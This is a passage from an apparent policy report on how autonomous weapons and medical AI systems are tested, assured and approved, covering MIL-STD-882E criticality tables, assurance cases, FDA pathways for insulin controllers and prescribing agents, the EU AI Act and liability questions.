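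A simulator also contains only the tricks its programmers thought of. Paul Scharre, in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), describes a DARPA trial in which engineers spent six days training a robot to detect approaching Marines. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach it undetected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed up as a fir tree. The robot had learned to detect people walking, so testing it on thousands more walking Marines would not have revealed the problem.

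Directive 3000.09 requires testing against an adaptive opponent. In such a test, the opposing team searches for failures instead of sampling them, so the test does not produce a failure rate. If a skilled team spends a month trying to make a drone attack a bus and fails, commanders learn that doing so is hard for a team with that knowledge and equipment. The test is more useful if the team knows how the drone's software works, because an enemy may capture a drone. Testers also need to be able to repeat the test when the enemy changes tactics.

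This work takes people, and in May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's central testing office to cut its staff from 94 to 46. The office, called the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, was created by Congress in 1983. It approves the test plans for major weapons and reports independently on the results. Hegseth also ended its contractor support, arguing that the office duplicated work done elsewhere. The armed services' own test agencies do run most of the trials, but they belong to the services that want the weapons. The central office had been overseeing more than 200 programmes, which is more than four for each of the 46 staff, and learned software is making each programme harder to test.

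### Choosing a comparator

If eye screening had to miss fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases, both the program and the human graders would fail. Whether an error rate is acceptable therefore depends on the alternative. It is fair to demand perfection for limits that ordinary code can enforce, such as a maximum dose. But demanding perfect judgement would exclude machines that make fewer mistakes than the people doing the job now.

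The FDA suggests comparing a device with the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or with a median clinician, according to Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026). The agency has not settled whether the median clinician should be a generalist or a specialist. The choice affects both the difficulty and the size of the trial. If clinicians miss 1 case in 100, about 300 cases without a miss are enough to show that the software is no worse.

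Even if a program and a typical doctor both miss 1 per cent of cases, the program can pose a new danger because it repeats the same mistakes in every clinic that uses it, whereas different doctors miss different cases. The program's errors may fall mostly on one group of patients, so testers should compare error rates for the worst-affected groups as well as the averages.

Sometimes the realistic alternative is no examination at all. Abràmoff and colleagues report that fewer than half of people with diabetes have eye examinations as often as recommended, and that ophthalmologists detected between 33 and 73 per cent of cases in earlier studies. Suppose 100 people have the eye disease. If 50 of them see an ophthalmologist who detects 73 per cent of cases, about 37 get a diagnosis. If software in primary care reaches 80 of them and detects 87 per cent, about 70 do. But if only 63 per cent of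 those 80 get a readable result, as in the German hospital, the number drops to about 44, unless the clinic refers everyone whose images fail.

For weapons, the median soldier would be a natural comparison, but nobody has published a good measurement of how often soldiers misidentify targets in combat. The alternative to using an autonomous weapon also varies by weapon. For a ship's automatic gun, the alternative is being hit, so the gun has to improve on that outcome without endangering nearby aircraft. Testers of a drone that chooses its own targets should compare it with soldiers who can wait for the radio link to return.

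If the agent would replace operators who already use software, the trial has to compare it with operators using that software. An operator with software may do better than either alone, or worse than the software alone if the operator overrules its correct decisions. The trial also has to reproduce the operators' real workload, including the number of agents each one supervises.

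## Safety standards and assurance cases

Test results are of little use unless engineers have worked out which failures could kill someone. Safety standards set out how to look for those failures and how much checking each piece of software needs. An assurance case then explains in writing why the evidence, including the tests, justifies using the system.

### The US military standard

The US military's general safety standard is the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E* (2012), which the Air Force updated in *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023). According to a 2024 presentation published by NDIA, a US defence industry association, a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard and was planning a successor, MIL-STD-882F. Safety rules issued by the Air Force in May 2026 still refer to MIL-STD-882E, so the successor doesn't appear to be in force yet.

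The standard covers mishaps, defined as unintended deaths, injuries and damage. This excludes the death of a missile's intended target but includes deaths on a bus that the missile hits by mistake. Engineers rate the severity and probability of the mishap each hazard could cause, and the two ratings together determine whether the risk is high, serious, medium or low. Unless the designers eliminate it, a hazard that could kill someone is always rated at least medium, however improbable it is.

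For software, the standard replaces probability with a measure of control, because engineers cannot work out from past data how often a particular software function will fail. It has five control categories:

- **Autonomous:** the software controls dangerous hardware, and nothing can detect and stop an error in time.
- **Semi-autonomous:** an independent safeguard has time to step in, or an operator must act at once on what the software displays.
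- **Redundant fault tolerant:** a person or another device must complete each command, and several independent safeguards cover each hazard.
- **Influential:** the software informs an operator, who does not have to act on it to prevent a mishap.
- **No safety impact:** the software neither controls anything dangerous nor supplies safety information.

"Autonomous" therefore means something different in the safety standard than in Directive 3000.09, where it depends on who selects the target. Under the standard, a weapon that selects its own targets could be semi-autonomous if an independent device can stop it in time.

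The category and the severity together give a criticality index, which sets the minimum amount of work:

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At index 1, engineers must analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. At index 2, they don't have to analyse the code, and at index 3, they don't have to analyse the design either. Index 4 requires only safety tests, and index 5 requires nothing more.

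### A fluid pump with and without an interlock

The battlefield machine described earlier adjusts a wounded soldier's fluid according to readings from a blood pressure cuff. Too much fluid can kill the soldier, so the severity is catastrophic. If nothing else can stop the pump, its controller is in category 1 and has an index of 1.

The designers now add an interlock, a separate circuit with its own flow sensor that closes a valve when the total reaches a cap. This moves the controller to category 2, but its index in the table is still 1, so the engineers must do as much work on it as before. To reach index 2, they would need several independent safeguards and a person or second device to complete each command. If the worst possible outcome were a permanent partial disability instead of death, the interlock alone would have moved the index from 1 to 2.

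The interlock does make the pump safer, which shows up in the risk rating. Another presentation published by NDIA explains that analysts typically assume the software will fail, and set its probability of failure to 1. If every controller will at some point order a fatal amount of fluid, and the interlock fails to stop it once in 5,000 times, the chance that a given pump causes a death during its life is:

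1 × 1/5,000 = 0.0002

This reduces the risk from high to serious by the example thresholds in the standard's appendix. But suppose one pump in 500 also develops a battery fault that makes the controller order too much and stops the valve from closing. The chance of a death rises to about 0.0022, and the risk is high again. A better valve would barely help, because nearly all the risk now comes from the shared battery.

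The standard allows high risks if they are formally accepted. If a programme skips the work that index 1 requires, its manager must record the software's contribution to risk as high, then either pay for the work or seek that acceptance. A representative of the system's users must agree before an official accepts any serious or high risk, but civilians who live near a battlefield have no such representative.

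Under MIL-STD-882E, designers should first try to eliminate a hazard, then change the design, add protective devices, add warnings, and rely on training and procedures last. They should avoid relying on procedures alone for hazards that could kill. Requiring someone to watch the machine is a procedure, so it ranks last. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) criticises the standard for giving little guidance on specific ways to reduce a risk of a given level.

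### The medical standards

Makers of medical devices manage risk under the international standard ISO 14971, which combines the severity of harm with its probability. Suppose a glucose sensor overstates blood glucose enough to cause an insulin overdose on one day in 1,000, and one in 100 of these overdoses causes a seizure. The risk to each wearer is 1 in 100,000 per day, but among 100,000 wearers there will be about one seizure a day.

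Under ISO 14971, the manufacturer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. If it cannot practicably reduce a risk any further, it may argue that the medical benefits outweigh that risk. This makes sense for an insulin pump, whose wearer gets both the risk and the benefit, but it would be much harder to defend for a weapon.

IEC 62304, a standard for medical software, was amended in 2015 and puts software in class C if a failure could contribute to death or serious injury, in class B if it could contribute only to a less serious injury, and in class A if the software cannot create an unacceptable risk. Like the military analysts, manufacturers must assume that the software will fail, but they may take external safeguards into account. The fluid pump's controller would be in class C without the interlock. If the interlock made the remaining risk acceptable, the controller could drop to class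 A, and its developers would no longer have to document and verify the detailed design of every unit.

The medical standard therefore gives manufacturers a stronger incentive to add an independent safeguard than the military one does for lethal hazards. It also relies more on that safeguard, because the controller may get much less scrutiny. If the safeguard runs on software, that software would normally be in class C.

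IEC 60601-1-10 covers controllers that measure a patient and adjust treatment based on the readings. It requires a fallback mode, and it requires manufacturers to describe how the patient's readings should behave under control, including how far they may overshoot the target and how long they take to settle. If the fluid pump aims for a blood pressure of 90 and the pressure briefly reaches 110, the excess could restart the bleeding even though the average looks fine. Patients also respond differently to the same amount of fluid, so a controller that is stable in one patient may overshoot in another.

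The report IEC TR 60601-4-1 gives guidance on describing a device's degree of autonomy. It divides a task into four steps: monitoring, generating options, choosing one and carrying it out. A person or a machine can do each step. An automated insulin system does all four for background insulin, but the wearer usually makes the choice for mealtime insulin. The report contains no binding requirements, and a higher degree of autonomy does not automatically mean more testing under it, though it can under the military standard.

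### A short assurance case

Following a standard shows that engineers did certain work, but not necessarily that the system is safe enough for a particular use. An assurance case has to argue that it is. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) notes that safety-critical industries have used assurance cases for more than fifty years. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) reports that the FDA asks infusion pump makers for them.

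A very short case for the fluid pump might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | In adults who have lost blood, the pump will not give a fatal excess of fluid. |
| Argument | A fatal excess can occur only if the controller orders too much and the interlock stays open. The interlock measures the flow itself and shares no parts with the controller. |
| Evidence | The valve closed at the cap in all 15,000 bench tests. An inspection found no shared parts, including batteries. |
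| Doubts | Cold may make the valve stick. The cap may be too high for a soldier with damaged lungs. |

By the rule of three, 15,000 tests without a failure support a failure rate of no more than 1 in 5,000. The engineers can address the first doubt, whether the valve works in the cold, by repeating the tests in a freezer. More tests of the valve would not resolve the second doubt, which is that the cap on the total dose may be too high for soldiers with lung injuries, because the valve would close correctly at a dose that already exceeded what was safe for them. The designers would have to lower the cap or exclude these soldiers, and excluding them would require a medic to recognise their injuries.

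The claim also does not cover the danger of giving too little fluid. A pump that never started would satisfy it, so a complete assurance case needs a second claim about keeping the patient alive.

### AMLAS and SACE

Engineers wrote the rules that the pump's controller follows, but a neural network that recognises vehicles gets most of its behaviour from training data, so its assurance case has to cover the data too. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a method for this, developed at the University of York.

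AMLAS has six stages. For a drone that hunts rocket launchers, the developers would first establish the network's role in the weapon and the hazards it could contribute to. They would then turn a general requirement, such as not attacking civilian vehicles, into a measurable one, such as mistaking fewer than 2 per cent of civilian lorries for launchers at dusk or in rain. The next three stages cover the training data, the training and the verification of the finished network on new data. In the last stage, the developers check that the network still works in the drone. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) explain in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* that a small on-board computer may store the network's numbers less precisely, which can make the network less accurate.

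Researchers have also used AMLAS for AI Clinician, which recommends doses of fluid and blood pressure drugs for patients with sepsis. Clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to work out together which treatments would be unsafe and how the software could lead to them. This was difficult because sepsis is unpredictable. A hazard in another system, which helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer, emerged only after deployment. The software could correctly detect cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue, an error that a test of detection alone would miss.

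The method produces a lot of paperwork. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies it to an emergency braking system for cars, reports 34 pieces of safety evidence for a single learned component.

A second York method, SACE, covers the whole autonomous system. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) sets out the current version. Developers must argue that the system is safe within its operating envelope and remains safe on leaving it. They must also describe the envelope in enough detail to reveal hazards. For an office robot, listing "walls" is not enough, because some sensors cannot detect glass ones.

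Developers look for dangerous decisions by checking each combination of the true situation, the machine's estimate of it, and the action the machine could take. An insulin pump can raise, lower, maintain or stop the flow. If glucose can be rising, steady or falling, and the pump can detect any of the three, correctly or not, there are 3 × 3 × 4 = 36 combinations. In one of them, the pump correctly detects that glucose is rising but leaves the flow unchanged. A better sensor would not prevent this error, because the fault is in the decision.

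SACE does not define "sufficiently safe", so someone has to decide what that means first, taking account of law, ethics and the system's benefits. It also leaves out the extra risks of several machines working together, so a safety case for one drone is not enough for a swarm.

### JSP 936 and new standards for AI

The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, sets rules for AI across the British armed forces. It applies to software that identifies targets and to language models used in personnel work. The ministry judges AI mainly by how people build and control it, so the document does not list forbidden systems.

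Teams must show that AI behaves safely when inputs fall outside its operating envelope. They must keep separate data for training, testing and independent verification, and include any new risks from the AI in the wider system's safety case. If AI replaces a person or an older machine, they may argue that the risk is no greater than before. The ministry also accepts that AI is sometimes too difficult to assure and says teams must not use it in those cases, but it gives no threshold for deciding when that applies.

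The ministry describes some of these rules as an "aiming point" because many of the supporting tools are unfinished. Teams that cannot comply with a rule may depart from it if they assess and manage the extra risk. Burges Salmon, a law firm, reports that the Defence AI Centre published a handbook in 2026 to help people apply the rules.

For military aircraft, the Military Aviation Authority's *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025) recommends that early uses of machine learning rely on models that stay fixed after training, with conventionally built monitors to limit what the whole system can do. This is much like using a simple controller to back up a complex one. The authority expects systems that keep adapting in use to be much harder to certify.

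The same notice mentions a process standard for AI in aviation that the industry bodies EUROCAE and SAE were developing together. In 2024, ISO and IEC published a technical report, TR 5469, on AI in systems that people depend on for safety. It distinguishes between AI that existing safety standards can cover, AI that needs additional methods, and AI for which no adequate methods are known. A small neural network whose possible outputs engineers can check might belong in the first group, while a language model that makes clinical judgements on its own would probably belong in the last. ISO and IEC have also worked on a follow-up, TS 22440, that would turn this guidance into requirements. In 2023, British and American standards bodies published BS/AAMI 34971, a guide to applying ISO 14971 to machine learning in medical devices.

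### Behaviour that nobody can specify

Traditional software standards assume that engineers can write down what the software should do and trace each requirement to the code that implements it. JSP 936 acknowledges that machine learning often breaks this link. At software criticality index 1, MIL-STD-882E requires engineers to analyse the code, but the code that runs a neural network is mostly repeated arithmetic. Reading it reveals almost nothing about why the network mistakes a bus for a tank, because the mistake comes from the numbers the network learned in training.

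Language-model agents can fail in too many different ways to list. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) argues that testing alone therefore cannot provide enough assurance for safety-critical use.

The usual approach is to specify limits on an agent's behaviour instead of the behaviour itself. The assurance case can then concentrate on a conventional monitor that enforces those limits. This works well for a maximum dose, but less well for bad advice, which such a monitor cannot recognise. In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) are cautiously optimistic that a combination of new methods could narrow the gap between autonomous AI and conventional safety-critical systems.

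### Thin evidence for language-model agents

AMLAS is mainly for networks trained on labelled examples, and Paterson and colleagues say they are not primarily concerned with language models. Research on agents is also young. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* identified 38 relevant studies from 2022 to 2026 and found weaknesses at every step. For example, developers may write the wrong safety rule or check the agent against an inaccurate model of the world.

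The survey also cites a benchmark of 2,000 test cases on which none of 16 popular agents scored above 60 per cent. According to the paper on three-layer architectures, the agents scored 30.4 per cent on safe behaviour, compared with 68.4 per cent on safe content. Newer agents would probably do better, and the benchmark doesn't measure how often an agent fails in ordinary use. But the difference between the two scores is a good reason not to treat a model's refusals in conversation as evidence of what it will do with tools.

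An honest assurance case for an agent that renews prescriptions would have stronger evidence for some claims than for others. The developers could show convincingly that the agent cannot renew a drug that is not on its approved list. But they would have only tests on a sample of conversations to support the claim that it will notice when a patient's answer reveals a new danger. If a patient could die because the second claim is false, a reviewer should judge the case by that claim.

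### Cases written to persuade

The company that writes an assurance case usually wants to sell the system, so it has an incentive to collect favourable evidence and stop looking once the argument seems complete. The 2018 study of practitioners lists this confirmation bias among the criticisms of assurance cases, along with weak guidance on building good arguments and poor treatment of uncertainty.

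The loss of an RAF Nimrod is the best-known example. In September 2006 the aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had prepared its safety case for the Ministry of Defence, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found the case full of errors. He concluded that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for some thirty years, and had treated the case largely as a paperwork exercise.

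One remedy is to have independent experts try to disprove the case. They need access to the system and the test data, because the document alone lets them check whether the argument is consistent but not whether the system works as described. Formal independence does not guarantee a proper review. Haddon-Cave criticised QinetiQ, the Nimrod project's independent adviser, for endorsing the work without checking it properly.

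Another remedy is to write the doubts into the case, as in the fluid pump example. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) calls these doubts "defeaters" and provides templates for recording them. Its researchers held two workshops in which people from the Ministry of Defence, its research laboratory and other organisations looked for reasons why an argument might fail. Such workshops make it normal for an engineer to point out a problem, which is harder in a meeting called to approve the system.

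Language models can also help look for gaps in a case. *LLMs as Judges* proposes a way to do this with formal review rules, but describes human involvement as crucial.

Recording doubts does not force anyone to act on them. When BAE Systems presented its work on the Nimrod as finished, more than 40 per cent of the hazards in its records were still marked open. Recorded doubts protect people only if a reviewer can withhold approval until the engineers have resolved each one or a named official has accepted the risk.

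## How autonomous medical systems are approved

When the FDA allows an insulin controller onto the market, it approves millions of future doses for patients it has not assessed individually. Much of its work is therefore stating which decisions the approval covers and on what conditions.

### The American path to market

A manufacturer first states what its product is for. This intended use, which the FDA judges partly from labels and advertising, determines whether software is a medical device. In 2024 Dexcom gave its over-the-counter glucose sensors a generative AI feature that makes wellness suggestions. The company said it did not need to submit the feature to the FDA, according to the trade news site MedTech Dive. If the feature told users how much insulin to inject, it would be a medical device. General-purpose chatbots currently escape FDA review for much the same reason, although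 many people ask them for medical advice.

The FDA sorts devices by risk. Class I devices, such as tongue depressors, only have to follow general rules, such as those on manufacturing quality. Class II devices usually also have to meet special controls, which are requirements written for one type of device. Class III is for the riskiest devices and, by default, any new type of device, even if it is low-risk.

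Insulin controllers have used all three main routes to market:

| Route | When it applies | What the manufacturer must show | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premarket approval | Class III devices | The device itself is safe and effective, usually from clinical trials | MiniMed 670G, 2016 |
| De Novo | A new type whose risks the FDA can manage with general or special controls | Those controls give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness | Control-IQ, 2019 |
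| 510(k) | A device much like one already on the market | The same intended use, no new kinds of safety question, and compliance with any special controls | Omnipod 5 algorithm, 2025 |

The MiniMed 670G, the first automated insulin delivery system, went through the FDA's full review. Three years later the FDA put Tandem's Control-IQ in class II, and other manufacturers could then seek clearance by comparing their controllers with it. The FDA took just under six months to clear a version of the Omnipod 5 algorithm this way (FDA, 2025).

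Comparing a new device with an earlier one saves companies from repeating work, but small differences can add up over several generations of products. The comparison also works poorly for some agents. A program that sends prescriptions may follow the same drug rules as one that only suggests them, but removing the doctor from the decision raises a safety question that didn't apply to the older program.

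It is unclear how the FDA counts devices that contain language models. In September 2026 a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the agency had authorised more than 1,500 devices with AI, none of which used generative AI. But UpDoc, which the FDA cleared through the 510(k) route, had announced in June that its insulin app includes a language model. Both statements could be true if the FDA regards only the locked dosing algorithm as the device, though neither the agency nor the company appears to have said so.

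### What special controls demand

The FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) sets out the rule that the Control-IQ decision produced for every later controller of the same type. "Interoperable" means that the controller can take readings from glucose sensors and send commands to pumps that are made separately. A controller that did well in a trial with an accurate sensor could later be paired with a poor one, so the rule generally allows it to work only with sensors and pumps that the FDA has cleared for the purpose.

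Manufacturers must provide clinical data from the kinds of people who will use the controller. If it works with several types of insulin, they need data on each or a good reason for leaving one out. The label must warn against use in children unless evidence shows it is safe for them. A separate study must show that ordinary users can operate the controller safely.

The manufacturer must also show that treatment stays safe when a connection fails and when it returns. The Omnipod 5's fallback for missing sensor readings is one way to meet this requirement. If the link to the pump drops just as the controller orders a dose, the controller must then find out whether the pump delivered it, since ordering it again could be as dangerous as never giving it. The controller must also record its commands, the pump's confirmations, malfunctions, alarms and lost connections, so that investigators can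 find out which component failed.

The rule repeatedly requires evidence that is "appropriate, as determined by FDA", but sets no maximum rate of dosing errors. The agency's rule for the glucose sensors sets numerical accuracy limits, which are easier to write because testers can compare each reading with a blood test. The right insulin dose depends partly on what the patient eats and does next. Leaving the standard to the FDA's judgement lets the agency account for such differences, but outsiders cannot tell from the rule how safe a controller has to be. Health Data Management's *FDA clears interoperable automated glycemic controller* reports that the agency acknowledged, when it authorised Control-IQ, that wrong doses could still occur.

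Much of this would apply to an agent that renews prescriptions, which also needs reliable inputs, a log and a plan for lost connections. But the insulin controller must also stay safe when it receives data outside specified bounds, and engineers cannot define such bounds for a patient's messages.

### Advice that a clinician can check

In 2016 Congress exempted some software that advises clinicians from this process, and in January 2026 the FDA relaxed its interpretation of the exemption. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, and it must use ordinary medical information to support or advise a health professional. The statute, quoted in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), also requires that the professional be able to "independently review the basis" for the software's recommendations, so that they don't have to rely primarily on it.

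A program that recommends a blood pressure drug is probably exempt from FDA review if it shows the doctor the patient's readings, a recent kidney test and the guideline it followed, because the doctor can check the reasoning. If the same program sends the prescription to the pharmacy by itself, the exemption no longer applies, because the doctor has nothing to review before the decision takes effect. The exemption also does not cover software that advises patients directly. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) confirms that the agency's existing device policies apply to such software when it meets the definition of a device.

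The exemption can also fail to apply when a doctor does make the decision, since even a clear explanation is of little use to a doctor who has ten seconds to read it. According to the National Law Review, the FDA will consider how urgent the decision is and how automated the software is when judging whether a clinician can really review the advice.

Developers have long struggled with the requirement to show the basis for a recommendation. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) describes the disclosure rules in the 2022 guidance as virtually impossible to meet, partly because companies did not know how much they could keep secret. Language models add another difficulty, because the explanation a model generates may not reflect how it produced its answer. A doctor can still check the advice against the patient's record, but that may take nearly as long as working out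 the treatment without the software.

*After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research* (Goodman and Morgan, 2026) warns that many generative tools that would probably have needed FDA approval under the old guidance can now reach clinics without it. A tool can be exempt if a doctor could check its advice, even if no doctor does. The trial in Pakistan showed that even trained doctors do not reliably filter out bad advice. A hospital could also connect an exempt program to its ordering system so that suggestions automatically became orders, and the program's maker might never find out.

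### ADVOCATE

The US government is also funding agents that are supposed to go through FDA review. In January 2026 the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), a federal research funder, announced a programme called ADVOCATE to build AI agents for people with heart disease. According to the American Hospital Association, the agents are meant to write and modify prescriptions, among other tasks. BenefitsPRO's *The Trump administration seeks to authorize generative AI in high-risk clinical care* (2026) describes the target as work a cardiologist could do over the phone, such as increasing a medication dose. ARPA-H told applicants in its *ADVOCATE Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* that "more automation is preferred".

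Heart failure is a sensible condition for trying autonomous medical systems. Doctors usually start several drugs at low doses and raise them over weeks or months, and patients can wait a long time for each adjustment. Nearly half of US counties have no cardiologist. But the adjustments are risky because some of these drugs can lower blood pressure too far or raise potassium enough to stop the heart.

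ARPA-H announced the winning teams in September 2026 and committed up to $33.7 million for the first year, out of a total of $62.7 million. Atman Health, Tempus AI and UpDoc will each develop an agent that deals with patients. UpDoc plans to keep the design it uses for insulin, in which a separate rules system written by clinicians checks every action the language model proposes. Stanford University will build a supervisory agent to watch the others. It will look for unusual outputs, apply fixed rules and then send difficult cases to a second AI agent for a deeper audit.

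Duke University will test the agents in five health systems, and Kaiser Permanente plans shadow tests and randomised trials across 21 medical centres. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory will evaluate the results independently.

The ADVOCATE teams building patient-facing agents must apply to the FDA within 24 months of their awards, by around September 2028. EverGlade's *ARPA-H Launches ADVOCATE to Transform Cardiovascular Care with Agentic AI* describes a schedule of two years of development and validation, then 15 months of large studies, with weaker teams dropping out along the way. As of early December 2026, the work has only just begun and no ADVOCATE agent has FDA authorisation.

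ARPA-H and the FDA belong to the same government department, and the FDA is helping to develop the regulatory framework during the programme. The FDA's involvement should prevent teams from spending two years on evidence it won't accept. It could also make the agency reluctant to refuse a product it has helped to shape, so the Johns Hopkins evaluation would be worth publishing in full, including any failures.

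### Europe's two sets of rules

In the European Union, a private organisation called a notified body checks most medical devices before they go on sale. The EU's device regulation puts closed-loop treatment systems, which measure the patient and adjust the treatment, in class III, its highest risk class. The FDA put Control-IQ in class II, so the same kind of system can face stricter review in Europe.

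The EU's AI Act adds a second set of duties. It treats an AI medical device as high-risk if a notified body must assess it, and the manufacturer must then design the device so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, override it and stop it in a safe state. This oversight is meant to reflect the system's risks and autonomy, and the Act does not require a person to approve each medical decision.

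The AI Act covers systems that infer how to act from their inputs, and probably excludes those that only follow rules written by people. A dosing program trained on patient data would therefore have to meet the Act's human oversight requirement, while an older rule-based controller with just as much control over the patient's treatment might not.

These duties will not apply to medical devices until 2 August 2028. Amendments adopted in July 2026 postponed them from 2 August 2027, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Device law continues to apply in the meantime. Stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment and education, have until 2 December 2027.

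Manufacturers wanted to comply with device law alone. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* explains that lawmakers refused, but gave the European Commission the power to remove duplicate requirements. A separate proposal from December 2025 would limit how far the AI Act applies to medical devices. If it passes before August 2028, the oversight duty may never apply to these devices in its present form.

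### Learner plates in Britain

In Britain, many developers of AI software declare their own products low-risk and register them without outside review. An independent commission set up by the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) concluded that some of these products may need more scrutiny, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. The commission also recommended fines for manufacturers that break the rules.

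The commission's most relevant proposal for autonomous systems is staged authorisation. A new model would first work under close supervision and tight limits, and would get fuller authorisation after it had been shown to perform safely in practice. The UK government's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares this to learner plates for new drivers. Minutes of a commission meeting, described in Patient Safety Learning's *Judge advanced AI systems like doctors, says government review*, suggest that agents should likewise have to perform well over time before taking on more complex work.

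The government accepted all 44 of the commission's recommendations on 6 October 2026, according to the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026). Acceptance does not change the law, so a company selling a medical agent in Britain still has to follow the existing device rules.

### Licensing an agent like a clinician

American states decide who may practise medicine, while the FDA decides which medical devices companies may sell. Both could regulate an agent that prescribes drugs. When Utah suspends its licensing rules for a trial, federal device law still applies, so a company with the state's permission to prescribe could also need the FDA's permission to sell its software.

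It is not entirely clear whether software that prescribes autonomously needs FDA approval. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA's August discussion paper uses prescribing as an example of what a fully autonomous device might do. This suggests that the agency regards such software as a device. But the FDA said the discussion paper does not address whether the agency's existing powers are sufficient to carry out the ideas in it, and Lenz thinks some of the proposals for controlling devices after they go on sale may need new legislation.

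A state can also forbid what the FDA allows. In an FDA pilot called TEMPO, selected companies collect data from real patients without first obtaining authorisation. One of them, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent. Illinois law would apparently forbid that service unless a licensed professional conducted the therapy. The Healthy Technology Act, the federal bill on AI prescribing, would at least clarify the order of approval for prescriptions by requiring both state and FDA authorisation.

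Supporters of licensing point out that medicine already regulates practitioners whose actions can't all be predicted. A young doctor passes examinations, works under supervision and gradually takes on harder cases, and a board can restrict or withdraw the licence if things go wrong. An agent that handles open-ended conversations is more like that doctor than like a hip implant. A licence could list the conditions the agent may treat and the drugs it may prescribe, and more could be added as evidence accumulates.

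The comparison fails partly because an agent can write far more prescriptions than a doctor. Suppose a doctor writes 5,000 prescriptions a year and makes a serious error in one of every 1,000, or five a year. An agent with the same error rate that writes a million prescriptions makes 1,000 serious errors, and a board that waits for complaints may not discover the pattern until hundreds of patients have been harmed. The agent also loses nothing when a board punishes it, because it has no career to protect, and its maker can replace it with a new version that the board has never examined.

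State licensing has practical drawbacks too. Medical boards employ few people who can test software, and each of the 50 boards could set a different standard. Sharif Vakili, UpDoc's chief executive, told MedTech Dive that without federal leadership companies face a patchwork of rules. He has a commercial interest in a single national approval, but patients also gain little when several states test the same software badly.

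The useful part of licensing is the gradual increase in responsibility, which a regulator can adopt without treating software as a doctor. The regulator should authorise a company for a specific version of its agent, so that the company can be fined and an untested update is not approved on the strength of an earlier version's record.

### Liability when no clinician decided

Suppose a laboratory test finds that a heart-failure patient's potassium is dangerously high, but a faulty connection keeps the result from reaching the agent that sets the patient's drug doses. The agent then raises the dose of spironolactone, a drug that can increase potassium in the blood, and the patient's heart stops.

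A court could blame the hospital for failing to maintain the connection, or the manufacturer for letting the agent raise the dose without a recent result. The doctor who enrolled the patient may not have been careless. A human supervisor who saw an alert and ignored it could also be liable, as could their employer. The agent itself cannot be sued. *AI in healthcare*, by the law firm Browne Jacobson, reports that a British legal taskforce has confirmed that AI has no legal personality in England and Wales.

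James Hennessy, a lawyer quoted by Managed Healthcare Executive, says the United States does not yet have enough case law to predict how courts will divide responsibility. A patient who sues a doctor or hospital usually has to prove negligence, while a claim against the manufacturer normally concerns a defect in the product. How far product law covers software on its own is unsettled.

How the FDA authorizes a device can affect an injured patient's ability to sue the manufacturer. In 1996 the Supreme Court decided that 510(k) clearance generally does not protect manufacturers from lawsuits under state law. In 2008 it held that premarket approval does protect them from many such lawsuits, because a jury should not impose safety requirements that differ from the FDA's. Patients injured by a device in the highest risk class may therefore have fewer legal options, on the theory that the FDA has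 already examined the device more thoroughly.

A revised EU product liability directive makes it easier to sue manufacturers. It treats software as a product and covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Injured patients do not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. If the technology is so complex that proving a defect would be excessively difficult, a court can presume one, provided the patient shows that a defect is likely.

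The British commission recommended that contracts between manufacturers and healthcare providers state who is responsible for which risks, partly so that frontline staff do not bear all the blame. It also wants patients to have access to redress when their care falls below a reasonable standard. Even when a contract settles which organisation pays, a patient seeking redress needs evidence of what the agent did, so records like those required of insulin controllers are as important in court as in engineering.

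Some injuries will be nobody's fault, because an agent may follow its approved rules, use correct information and still harm a patient through a rare reaction that a good doctor would not have foreseen either. The United States taxes each vaccine dose to compensate people for rare injuries, and they do not have to prove negligence. A small charge on each decision by an autonomous agent could pay for a similar fund. Manufacturers would still need to face lawsuits for avoidable errors, because otherwise they would have less reason to prevent them.

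## How autonomous weapons are approved before development and use

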